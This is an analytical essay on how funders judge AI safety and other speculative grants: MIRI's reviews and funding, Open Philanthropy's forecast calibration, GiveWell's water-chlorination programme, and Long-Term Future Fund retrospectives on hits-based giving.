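| One reviewer was unimpressed | 28% |
| One reviewer was favourable | 46% |
| All twelve were unimpressed | 9% |
| Exactly one of the twelve was favourable | 19% |
| At least one of the twelve was favourable | 36% |

Even a group that has made no progress has a 72% chance of pleasing at least one of twelve reviewers. If a funder hears only that somebody liked the work, and doesn't know how many people read it, that is much weaker evidence than a favourable opinion from one reviewer chosen in advance. If the funder knows that the other eleven were unimpressed, the probability that the group has made progress should fall from 30% to 19%. A funder that would expand a grant at 40% should do so if it asks a single reviewer who likes the work, but not if it asks twelve and only one does.

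Twelve unfavorable reviews lower the probability to 9% if the reviewers err independently, but leave it at 28% if they all share the same tastes. The actual reviewers were somewhere between these two cases. They had read different papers, but the advisers discussed their impressions with Open Philanthropy's staff at a day-long meeting before Open Philanthropy reached its conclusions.

MIRI deserves only a little credit for predicting the reception, because a group doing poor work could have made the same prediction, especially if it had seen earlier reviews of its papers. Soares's four forecasts averaged a 16% chance of "good", and the invented rates give a similar figure of 13%. But if reviewers instead liked 35% of groups that have made progress and 5% of those that haven't, the overall share of favourable reviews would be almost the same, at 14%. A poor review would then lower the probability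 that a group has made progress to 23%, and a favourable one would raise it to 75%. A funder can't learn which pair of rates is right from an accurate forecast of how often reviewers will approve. The funder would need some other way of knowing which groups had made progress.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support early and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, raising the annual amount from $500,000 to $1.25 million. The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

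Such a reviewer might be much harder to please than the invented ones. If this person would praise 20% of the groups that had made progress but only 2% of the others, a good review would raise the probability that a group had made progress from 30% to 81%. The review would be weaker evidence if Open Philanthropy had asked many eminent researchers before it found an enthusiast, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many had read the work. The reviewer remained anonymous, and when an outsider later asked for the reasoning, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share it. Other donors could see that the review had changed the funder's mind but couldn't check whether the change was justified.

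The review did not persuade most of the advisers, and on balance their opinions left Open Philanthropy still sceptical of the research. But Open Philanthropy thought there was now a more robust case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Dewey wrote that year that he saw about a 10% chance that agent foundations work, if it reached maturity, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. He wanted to fund some of it, but thought MIRI was already about the right size for the purpose and was ambivalent about paying for growth.

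For a funder who expects heavy-tailed returns, 10% can be well above the funding threshold. In that case, the review can affect how much to give MIRI but not whether to fund it. Some of the increase was also unrelated to the review. Open Philanthropy had limited its 2016 grant partly because a large one might look like a strong endorsement, and it worried less about that once it had made more grants in the field.

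The 2016 grant contributed little to this new information. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, MIRI had already found the logical induction result and was writing it up. MIRI also had at least $2.4 million in reserve, so it would almost certainly have finished the paper without the grant. Open Philanthropy could probably have learned the same thing by waiting a few months and paying an expert to read the paper. The $500,000 may have had direct value by supporting MIRI's researchers, but the information that led to the next grant came from the review.

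Two outside observers bet $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI would be more favourable. The sceptic, who was the critic of MIRI mentioned above, lost, and wrote that MIRI seemed to be doing better on a crucial problem than he had supposed. But the bet was about a funder's opinion, which had depended largely on one reviewer's opinion. (Forecasts that an expert will approve of a project have the same limitation.)

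### Larger grants with less to review

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described new research directions and a decision to keep research private by default. Outsiders would therefore have less research to judge just as the grants were getting larger.

Open Philanthropy had also changed how it set grant amounts. For the February 2019 grant, it used a small committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers. Members read material from several organisations, met to discuss it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Each organisation's grant was the average of the amounts they proposed for it. MIRI (2019) announced a grant of $2,112,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) shows that a top-up in November brought it to $2,652,500.

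The February 2020 grant came from the same committee and was worth $7,703,750 over two years. Together with money still due from 2019, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, nearly nine times the annual support of 2016. MIRI (2020) estimated that this was roughly 60% of its expected budget.

In both years Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before. In 2016 it had planned to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, but it mentioned no new technical review in either of its short public explanations. It said only that the 2020 figure came from the committee's combined judgments. Committee members may have known things they could not publish. MIRI was also growing, so a funder that wanted to cover a steady share of its budget would pay more each year even if its opinion didn't change.

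Averaging the committee members' opinions can't remove errors they share, for instance because they rely on the same conversations with a grantee. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) that it had difficulty understanding these grantees well enough to provide what it considered sufficient oversight. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. Donors who gave to a grantee because Open Philanthropy had done so weren't adding an independent judgment.

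### The work that failed was not the work under review

In December 2020, ten months after the largest grant, MIRI (2020) announced that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Exploratory grants rarely produce such an apparently clear result, but it does not directly test the reviewers' judgments, because the project was private research that MIRI began in 2017, after the reviewers had finished.

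The 2016 reviewers had assessed agent foundations, and the review that led to the 2017 grant praised a result from the same programme. The 2017 grant was for general support. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) describes MIRI exploring new directions while continuing with agent foundations, so the money could pay for either. MIRI later said that the new directions had been its largest focus. The failure of those directions doesn't show whether the 2016 review was right, because that review assessed a different programme.

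MIRI's researchers continued their work on agent foundations and in 2020 published new theoretical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is true. A revised version of the draft that had divided the 2016 reviewers also appeared in a logic journal. Its publication is some evidence that the mathematics was sound and interested logicians, but it doesn't show that the work will make AI safer.

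The failure is better evidence about the grants than about the agenda. A funder giving general support relies on an organisation's judgment, including its choice of what to work on next. Here the funder learned that MIRI's leaders had spent more than three years on a direction they no longer believed in, and that they were willing to say so in public. One failure can't show that the grants were a mistake, since a funder hoping for rare successes expects most of its grants to fail. But it does show that a favourable review of one result may be a poor guide to what an unrestricted grant will pay for.

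The failure also didn't make the next funding decision obvious. Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the underlying theory. A funder might reasonably pay another team to try the same idea if the execution was at fault, but should stop funding it if the theory was wrong. The news also came less than halfway through a two-year grant, so it could have little effect on money already committed.

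In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, ahead of research. It thought alignment research, its own included, was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. It had also found policymakers and the public more receptive to its warnings than it had expected. This shift is stronger evidence about what MIRI's leaders thought they could achieve in the time available than about whether agent foundations was a good idea in 2016, because a sound research programme can still be too slow.

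### Were the 2016 reviewers right?

The reviewers judged both the progress and the relevance of MIRI's work. Logical induction gives some reason to think they undervalued the progress made in the two papers that led to it. But the evidence that logical induction was itself important is largely another expert's opinion. Experts disagreed about MIRI's work, and nothing that happened later shows whose judgment was better.

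Later events can at least partly test the advisers' view of the work's relevance, which was that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning underlies all the leading AI systems, and transformative AI before 2036 looks much more likely than it did then, so the advisers were right to take that scenario seriously. But the arrival of powerful deep learning systems doesn't show that the work was unhelpful. Someone would still have to show that ideas from agent foundations had no useful part in making those systems safe.

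Soares agreed that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on formal logic, and that by default people would not have a deep, principled understanding of how the first very capable ones reasoned. He thought the real disagreement was probably about two other questions. He expected that aligning such systems without that understanding would be much harder than the advisers thought, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI came first.

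MIRI's failure in 2020 to open up a different route to advanced AI modestly supports the advisers' doubts on the second question. Soares described the project as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.

The first question remains open, and the grants that were meant to inform the dispute over the agenda ended without settling it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still called this kind of research one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety. If alignment turns out to be manageable without a deep theory of reasoning, the advisers will have been right about relevance. Even if MIRI was right that such a theory is needed, it may have been wrong about its own chances of finding one.

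## Open Philanthropy's forecasts: what milestones can and cannot show

The conditions for renewing MIRI's 2016 grant were too vague to test, but the same year Open Philanthropy's staff began recording predictions they could later check. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* explains that the aim was to state the predictions already implicit in grant decisions and see how accurate they were.

Open Philanthropy's template for grant write-ups has an optional section for forecasts. The investigator, the staff member recommending the grant, enters a probability, an event and a date, for example a 30% chance that the grantee will produce a certain outcome by the end of 2021. The investigator later marks the prediction true, false or "not assessed", usually while considering a renewal.

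Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed his colleagues' predictions up to March 2022. Of the 2,850 they had made, 1,345 had come due, and they had marked 743 of those true or false. The funder does not appear to have published another accuracy review since. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, announced that the funder's internal forecasting work would be "less public". In March 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its fund for outside forecasting projects, though it says its own grantmakers still often predict how grants will turn out.

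### Calibration and resolution

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Open Philanthropy's was good over most of the range. (In this table, a prediction on a boundary counts in the lower band.)

| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
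| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The exception is the top band, where only five of eight predictions came true. Eight is a small sample, but if such events really happened 90% of the time, three or more misses in eight would occur only about 4% of the time. One reader argued that there were also weaker signs of overconfidence elsewhere, at both ends of the scale. Open Philanthropy fitted a straight line to the results and found some evidence for this.

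Good calibration is easy to achieve without knowing anything. About half of the 743 events happened, so an investigator who said 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated. But those forecasts would have had no *resolution*, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

The Brier score measures both. For each prediction, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it, then average the results. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, which Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, splits into three parts:

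Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and here it is close to zero. Uncertainty depends only on the share of events that happened and is highest when half of them do. Resolution could have been as high as 0.25 but was 0.037. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting the events into two equal groups, one in which 69% happen and one in which 31% do. In the actual data, 68% of the predictions above 50% came true, compared with 35% of the rest.

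Prieto cites Muehlhauser's explanation that calibration mostly requires self-knowledge and training, while resolution requires research into each question. Investigators typically produced a forecast in seconds or minutes. They may also have chosen to forecast the events they were least sure about, which would lower resolution.

### What the predictions were about

These scores pool predictions about very different things. Prieto published seven examples, and five of them cover the main types.

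| What it measures | Example | What remains unknown if it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and growth | 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK | Whether the staff achieve anything |
| Outputs | 70% chance that a project will find about 100 advocates and groups to fund | Whether they are worth funding |
| Renewal | 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant | Whether the funder is right |
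| Expert approval | 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the work "very good" after two years | Whether the expert is right |
| Effects in the world | The grantee will help secure more than 20 pledges to stop caging hens | Whether companies keep the pledges, and whether they would have made them anyway |

Hiring and outputs are milestones of delivery because they show whether the grantee did what it planned. Pledges to stop caging hens are closer to a milestone of impact, but the prediction about them could come true without the pledges being carried out. They would improve the lives of more than 20 million hens "if implemented".

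When a funder forecasts whether it will renew a grant, it is partly predicting its own behaviour. Open Philanthropy expected to renew MIRI's grant after the first year whatever happened, so it could have predicted renewal confidently and correctly without learning anything about MIRI's research.

Open Philanthropy (2016) gave UC Berkeley $5.56 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In a published forecast, Open Philanthropy put the chance at 50% that the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year after two years and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, more than half of the spending target. Size and reputation were relevant because one aim was to establish AI safety as an academic field, but the forecast could come true without the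 centre's research making any AI system safer.

A funder can forecast a milestone perfectly and still learn little about whether a research direction is good. The earlier funder gives a direction a 10% chance of being good and needs 16.7% to justify follow-up funding. Suppose 80% of groups with a good direction hire two researchers within a year, as do 70% of the others. Overall, 71% of groups do, so a funder who forecasts 71% each time is perfectly calibrated, and one who foresees exactly which groups will hire gets a perfect Brier score of 0. But a group that hires has only an 11% chance of having a good direction, and a group that doesn't has a 7% chance, so the funder declines follow-up funding either way.

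A milestone is more useful for the follow-up decision the more often good directions reach it compared with bad ones. The Brier score measures only how well the funder predicts the milestone, so, as with MIRI's reviewers, accurate forecasts can't show how useful it is. Technical measures of progress and later funding from other donors, which alignment funders also use as proxies, have the same problem.

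Pooling predictions can also hide bad forecasts about impact. Investigators gave 130 predictions a probability between 60% and 70%, and 86 (66%) came true. Suppose 13 of the 130 were about effects in the world and only four of those came true. Then 70% of the other 117 would have come true, and the band would still look well calibrated. A reader suggested separating predictions about effects in the world from those about organisations and people's opinions. In 2022, Open Philanthropy doubted that it could do this at scale, but a language model could now do a first sort with little effort.

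### A programme that met its targets

A large health grant shows how far delivery and impact can diverge. In January 2022 GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommended that Open Philanthropy give up to $64.7 million to Evidence Action, a charity that installs chlorine dispensers beside rural water sources in Kenya, Malawi and Uganda. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* (2022) lists three forecasts. Two gave a 70% chance of finding enough promising new countries for the programme, and neither came true. The third, which was the closest to impact, gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 GiveWell would still estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. GiveWell couldn't score it because it had not updated its estimate in time.

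GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reports that Evidence Action installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as planned. At the end of 2023 it was running about 53,000 in total, slightly more than GiveWell had expected. Evidence Action's own monitoring suggested that 56% of people were chlorinating their water, compared with a projected 55%.

A separate study in Kenya then found much lower use, which prompted further surveys. *Looking Back to Give Better* (GiveWell, 2026) puts the number of people chlorinating their water at about a third of the original estimate. GiveWell staff think most of the gap arose because the people collecting the monitoring data departed from the written procedure, for instance in how they chose households. GiveWell decided not to renew its support in Malawi and Uganda. Evidence Action is ending the programme in Malawi and cutting it to 55% of its current reach in Uganda.

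This information was clearly valuable, since it changed a follow-up decision. But it came from independent surveys, and the forecasts and delivery targets had not indicated it. The surveys measured chlorine use rather than child deaths, so GiveWell relies on trials of other water programmes to estimate the effect on deaths. In 2025, it estimated that the dispensers reduced deaths among young children by about 6%, with a middle range of 3% to 10%.

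An alignment funder can count papers and new staff much as GiveWell counted dispensers, but it can't do the equivalent of a household survey if the research is meant for AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Missing scores and long horizons

The 743 scored predictions may not be typical of the 1,345 that had come due. Open Philanthropy lists 115 as "not assessed", some because the wording was too vague or checking would have taken too long. Another 487 were overdue for scoring, mainly because investigators wait until a renewal to score predictions about active grants. Among the scored predictions, 51% came true. Nobody outside the organisation can tell how many of the overdue ones did, but the combined figure would be 59% if 70% of them came true and 43% if only 30% did.

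Investigators also chose which events to predict and scored their own predictions. Prieto warned that they might pick easy events or score ambiguous ones generously without realising it. Only 2% of the predictions were about something going wrong, too few to test whether investigators were too optimistic.

Forecasts with longer horizons were about as accurate as shorter ones. This seems encouraging, but it is almost no evidence about the accuracy of ten-year forecasts. About half of all the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and 13% had horizons of four years or more. Investigators did not begin making forecasts until early 2016, so the only four-year forecasts that could have come due by March 2022 were those made in the first two years or so.

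The result probably arose because investigators made long-range forecasts only when the question seemed manageable. Prieto notes that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened in the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers set the questions, but tended to improve on PredictionBook, a website where users choose their own. An alignment funder usually can't choose an easier question, because it needs to know whether a method will work on much more capable systems.

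Older forecasts can't supply the missing evidence. Besides the vague wording and missing data described earlier, Muehlhauser found that past forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they had been 50% confident in each, but very overconfident if they had been 90% confident. He also usually had no simple forecasting method to compare the predictions with, so he couldn't tell whether a correct one had been difficult to make. The closest evidence came from Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts, but only a few of their ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005.

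Muehlhauser also admitted that most of Open Philanthropy's questions were imprecise, because the factors that mattered most to a grant decision were impossible to state precisely or would take too much work to. This biases the questions towards delivery, because an investigator can write a scorable prediction about hiring much more easily than one about whether a theory of AI behaviour is correct.

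### What cheap forecasts are good for

Even so, the practice takes very little effort, and the usual alternative is to record no expectations. If an investigator writes that success "seems likely", the person approving the grant can't tell whether that means 55% or 90%. A number also makes it harder to decide afterwards that everyone had expected the result. Soares's forecasts of MIRI's reviews were useful for this reason, since nobody could later claim that the warmest review had been predictable.

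Forecasts about delivery can also reveal mistakes that affect later funding. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews the 198 forecasts that had resolved out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. The resolved forecasts showed mild overconfidence, and GiveWell concluded that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. An alignment funder with the same habit would overestimate what it can learn from its grants. At the 20% annual rate of loss in the earlier example, a result that arrives in year five instead of year three is worth 36% less than the funder expected.

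There is less evidence that forecasting improved Open Philanthropy's grants. According to Prieto's slides, accuracy did not seem to be improving over time, and some staff saw little value in forecasts that were disconnected from decisions. When a reader asked how the forecasts affected grantmaking, the reply was that they were probably just one piece of evidence among several.

Another reader proposed that someone other than the investigator choose the questions, so that the forecasts would cover what matters for the decision rather than what is easy to predict. Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar but found it hard to scale up because outsiders lacked context and much of the information was confidential. Investigators could also use the test from aid research described earlier, which would be easier, by noting beside each forecast whether its outcome would change their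 decision to renew.

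## The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants, reviewed two years later

Open Philanthropy's investigators wrote down what they expected from their grants, though they tended to predict events that were easy to check. The Long-Term Future Fund recorded less. It pooled donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and time, and made small grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, including risks from AI. Its managers did not usually forecast outcomes. They scored each grant from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact, as one of them explained in *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* (2020).

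Such scores are hard to check afterwards, because many of the grants were bets on people. In April 2019 the fund recommended grants worth $923,150. Three were for independent researchers. A fund manager chose them partly because the manager had learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with them, and MIRI's researchers were to judge their work. Another grant was for a doctoral student studying how to limit an AI system's side effects. The manager who recommended it thought this line of work very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems, but admired the student's approach and relied on the judgment of other researchers who were more enthusiastic. It isn't clear that the grant would have failed if the work came to nothing.

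### What a quick search could find

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) examined the grants from November 2018 and April 2019, about two years after the later round. He searched for each grantee on Google and on two discussion forums, and consulted few other people. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23, worth $803,650, into five categories.

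| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 (22%) | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 (18%) | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 (10%) | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 (14%) | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 (36%) | $48,000 |

When a reader asked Sempere whose expectations he meant, he replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the fund had stated for it, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

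The six grants he could find little about were the largest on average. The share of the money that went to projects that met or beat expectations is between 41%, if all six failed, and 76%, if all six succeeded.

Sempere was at first inclined to count a grant as a failure if he could find no results from it. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder who counts only public papers will make this mistake more often in alignment research than in most fields, because some groups deliberately keep their results private, as MIRI did from 2018.

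He did notice some patterns. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were more successful, and so were researchers with a well-defined plan. He warned that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. A collaborator who read his private grant-by-grant notes said that few of the results were surprising, and that a regular reader of the two forums could have guessed most of them from the list of names. If so, the fund could have learned much of this before it paid anyone. (The collaborator's guesses and Sempere's verdicts may also have relied on the same forum posts.)

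### Nearly a million views, and what they did

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, because he thought publishing a mistaken one could hurt the grantee. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view. Miles also had other income, so the grant was only partly responsible for the views, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected.

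Sempere said the grant's value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society in some broader way, but he could not measure that. The same view count is consistent with very different costs per new researcher. At 7 cents a view, the cost is $7,000 if one view in 100,000 leads someone into alignment research who would not have entered it otherwise, and $700,000 if it takes ten million views.

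Better evidence would have to come from the viewers. In a later discussion of the fund's grants, one participant knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos, but of nobody who had made that decision because of a popular game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The game had drawn more than 450,000 players in 11 days. Another participant replied that several people had mentioned first encountering AI safety ideas through it. So two well-connected people could disagree about whether a project with a large audience had any lasting effect. A survey of new researchers would help, though people are not always right about what changed their minds.

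Sempere's other published assessment was of a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. The organiser told him that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it became self-supporting, and that it was running 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected. But he also wrote that the case for the centre's impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier, so he knew no more than before about whether it was worth funding.

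### The case for expecting failure

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He compares two $1 million grants, one that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he regards them as equally good.

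Karnofsky suspected that the best philanthropy looks more like the second grant. He thought a few *hits*, grants worth many times as much as a typical one, might account for much of the total value, as they do in venture capital. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Philanthropists may also be better placed than governments and companies to back ideas that few people believe in, because they don't have to satisfy voters or make a profit.

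These examples show that hits happen, but a funder also needs to know how many failures to expect for each one. That number can't be worked out from famous successes, because nobody compiles a list of the bold grants that came to nothing. As Karnofsky says, a portfolio that contained the Green Revolution and many failures would still have done very well. The proposal *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* included a $1,500 offer to anyone who would carry out a study to find the hit rate.

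Karnofsky also argued that a funder will miss some of the best opportunities if it requires strong evidence, defers to expert opinion, or avoids grants it can't fully justify in writing. He accepted that Open Philanthropy would often look overconfident and underinformed to outsiders, and would run some risk of being so. Accepting this is reasonable if hits come from ideas most people reject, but it leaves outsiders with little besides the results to judge the grants by.

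### The argument over a 30–40% success rate

Sempere summarized his findings as a success rate of 30% to 40%. The same table could also support a rate of 26% if only grants that beat expectations count as successes, or 65% if grants that met expectations also count and the six unknowns are excluded.

Part of him found the result disappointing, but he thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One reader's first reaction was that results this good meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another reader set aside the unknowns and noted that the other grants split almost evenly, with six above expectations, five in line with them and six below. This reader took the split as a sign that the fund had realistic expectations for its grants.

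Sempere replied to the second view by asking when a low success rate could be a good sign. Suppose a fund can choose between sure things worth 1 unit each and long shots, of which one in 20 is worth 100 and the others nothing. The average long shot is worth 5, so a fund whose grants nearly all succeed is probably funding too many sure things. But suppose a grantee's results can range from small to enormous, and grantees who achieve a moderate success are more likely to achieve a huge one. Then successes are a good sign and repeated failures are a bad one. Sempere thought this better described organisations such as GovAI, an AI governance research group.

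The reader who had called for more risk worried that the fund's managers might favour proposals that looked like sensible bets and systematically miss the outliers. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, later gave this worry some support. Replying to Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she wrote that managers had little time and relied heavily on their personal networks, which made them less likely to find promising applicants they didn't already know. But the reader conceded that the share of grants above or below expectations had no straightforward bearing on whether managers were missing outliers. A single grant that Sempere had classed as "not as successful as hoped" could even have produced 99% of the total impact.

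When returns are heavy-tailed, a fund's total value depends mostly on the size of its largest success, which a success rate doesn't measure. Suppose two funds each make 23 grants and have 11 successes, a success rate of 48%. In the first, every success is worth 1 unit, so the total is 11. In the second, ten are worth 1 and the eleventh is worth 100, so the total is 110. A third fund with 22 failures and one success worth 100 has a success rate of 4% but is worth nine times as much as the first. Sempere's top category had no upper limit, so it could include successes of very different sizes. He later said that ignoring total value was one of the things he liked least about the review.

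### What 23 grants can show about hits

Counting hits would be more useful. Suppose a hit is worth 100 units and a funder wants to know whether hits make up 1% or 5% of its grants. At 5%, its money does five times as much good.

If 1% of grants are hits, the chance of seeing none in 23 grants is 0.99^23, or 79%. If 5% are hits, it is 0.95^23, or 31%. Seeing no hits is therefore 2.6 times as likely under the lower rate. A funder who initially considered the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a 72% probability, which is weak grounds for closing a fund.

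This assumes the evaluator would recognise every hit. If evaluators recognise only half, perhaps because the work is private or its importance is not yet clear, the two chances become 89% and 56%. Their ratio falls to 1.6, and the funder's probability for the lower rate rises only from 50% to 61%.

One disputed grant can reverse the conclusion. Exactly one hit in 23 grants is twice as likely at a 5% hit rate as at 1%, so in that case the funder should put a 67% probability on the higher rate. Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, included the grants to Miles among those she considered "great". If she is right and the early grant to him was a hit, the early grants modestly favour the higher rate. If Miles's viewers would have entered the field anyway, and no other grant was a hit, the lower rate is more likely. Nobody can tell from Sempere's table which is true. The five grants he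 left out could also change the result, since at a 5% hit rate there is a 23% chance that at least one of them was a hit.

A longer record would help with some of this. The fund eventually made more than 820 grants, which should include about 8 hits if the hit rate is 1% and 41 if it is 5%, a difference too large to be obscured by chance alone. But a funder still can't tell the two rates apart without knowing what share of hits it recognises. If the rate is 5% and evaluators notice only a fifth of the hits, they will count about as many as if the rate were 1% and they noticed them all, however many grants they examine.

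Comparing ways of choosing grants also requires a large number of grants. In 2020 a fund manager hoped that reviewing past grants would show whether the fund should seek consensus or support anything that at least one manager was excited about. The managers' scores showed which grants they had disagreed about, but if 5% of those were hits, compared with 1% of the others, a funder would need about 300 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The fund made 34 grants in 2020, according to Bergal.

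### When exploration is only variance

To see how much learning adds to a wide spread of speculative grants, suppose a funder gives one unit of money to each of 20 research directions. One direction returns 10 units of benefit per unit spent, and the rest return nothing. The funder then puts 20 more units into the direction that looks best.

The first round returns 10 units whether or not the funder learns anything. If the funder picks the good direction with probability *q*, the second round returns 200*q* units on average. A random pick would be right one time in 20, so learning adds 200 × (*q* − 1/20) units on average.

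| Chance of picking the good direction (*q*) | First round returns | Second round returns, on average | Added by learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 35% | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 90 |

If the funder picked at random among the directions with good reviews, *q* would be about 10% with the 60/30 review from the earlier example and about 35% with the 80/10 review.

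At 5% the funder has learned nothing, and the second round has a one-in-20 chance of returning 200 units. Spreading the money evenly again would have returned 10 units for certain. The average is the same, so concentrating the money only adds variance. If 20 funders did this independently, on average one would back the right direction, get the 200 units, and mistakenly believe that its early grants had shown it where to look.

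With costs and benefits in the same units, the first round loses money because it spends 20 to get 10. The two rounds together break even only if *q* is at least 15%, so this funder needs to learn something from the first round. But if the good direction returned 30 per unit instead of 10, the first round would return 30 on 20 spent. The funder should then pay for that round even if it never finds out which of the 20 directions was good.

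Karnofsky's argument works in this second way, relying on the direct value of rare hits. It would hold even for a funder that learned nothing from its grants, provided that hits were common or large enough. So a fund can reasonably make hits-based grants without a good way to evaluate them, as long as it doesn't also justify the failed grants by what it learned from them.

### Later attempts to evaluate the fund

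The fund grew quickly and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Its managers generally worked on it for 3 to 10 hours a week, and applications overwhelmed them. Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports and let some grants stay out of the public record. Those grants accounted for 11% of the money given from January 2022 to April 2023. She saw a tradeoff between adding to public knowledge and making more good grants, and thought the fund had chosen correctly. If most of a fund's value comes directly from its grants, she may well be right, but the choice left outsiders with less to learn from.

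The fund also received an outside evaluation in 2023, when Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and advises them on where, recommended it as a top-rated fund in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. In *Evaluation report*, which assessed a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy, Townsend (2023) found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund to the other, and Giving What We Can decided to split one of its own budgets equally between them. He explained that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and that direct feedback on results is hard to find. The team had about ten researcher-days for each organisation, including planning. His favourable verdict on Longview rested largely on how it chose grants, and a funder with good procedures could still have a high or low share of grants that succeed.

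Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, pointed to a $100,000 grant from 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae found no sign of the game. The manager who evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said most early-stage projects of this kind end the same way.

A commenter distinguished between kinds of failure that Sempere's categories had not separated. Research may produce nothing even when the researcher does everything right, and a career change may not work out. But someone paid to make a game or a video should rarely fail to make it, and the uncertainty should be about whether it influences anyone. If many of these grantees deliver nothing, the funder has a vetting problem, which hits-based giving does not excuse.

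The same discussion may include a failure that taught the fund something. A member of the fund's team was no longer excited about such grants, partly because progress reports on "speculative advocacy" had rarely been encouraging, so the reports did inform a follow-up decision. However, the fund had made few grants of this type, and it had made this one when money was unusually plentiful. By 2024 money was scarcer and the standard for funding was higher, so the fund might have stopped even without the reports.

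Grantees sent the fund a progress report every six months, so its managers knew more than the public did. The managers agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of its grants. It had commissioned some work on this but was "unhappy with the results". The fund gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators did a poor job or had too little evidence.

Participants suggested spending 2% to 8% of the budget on evaluation. At 2%, evaluation breaks even if it makes the remaining grants about 2% more valuable, but evaluators who can't recognise most hits might not achieve even that. Another suggestion, which would cost almost nothing, was to mark in advance which grants were long shots, so that nobody could use the label afterwards to excuse a failure. This would work better if the funder also wrote down what would count as a hit and how many it expected.

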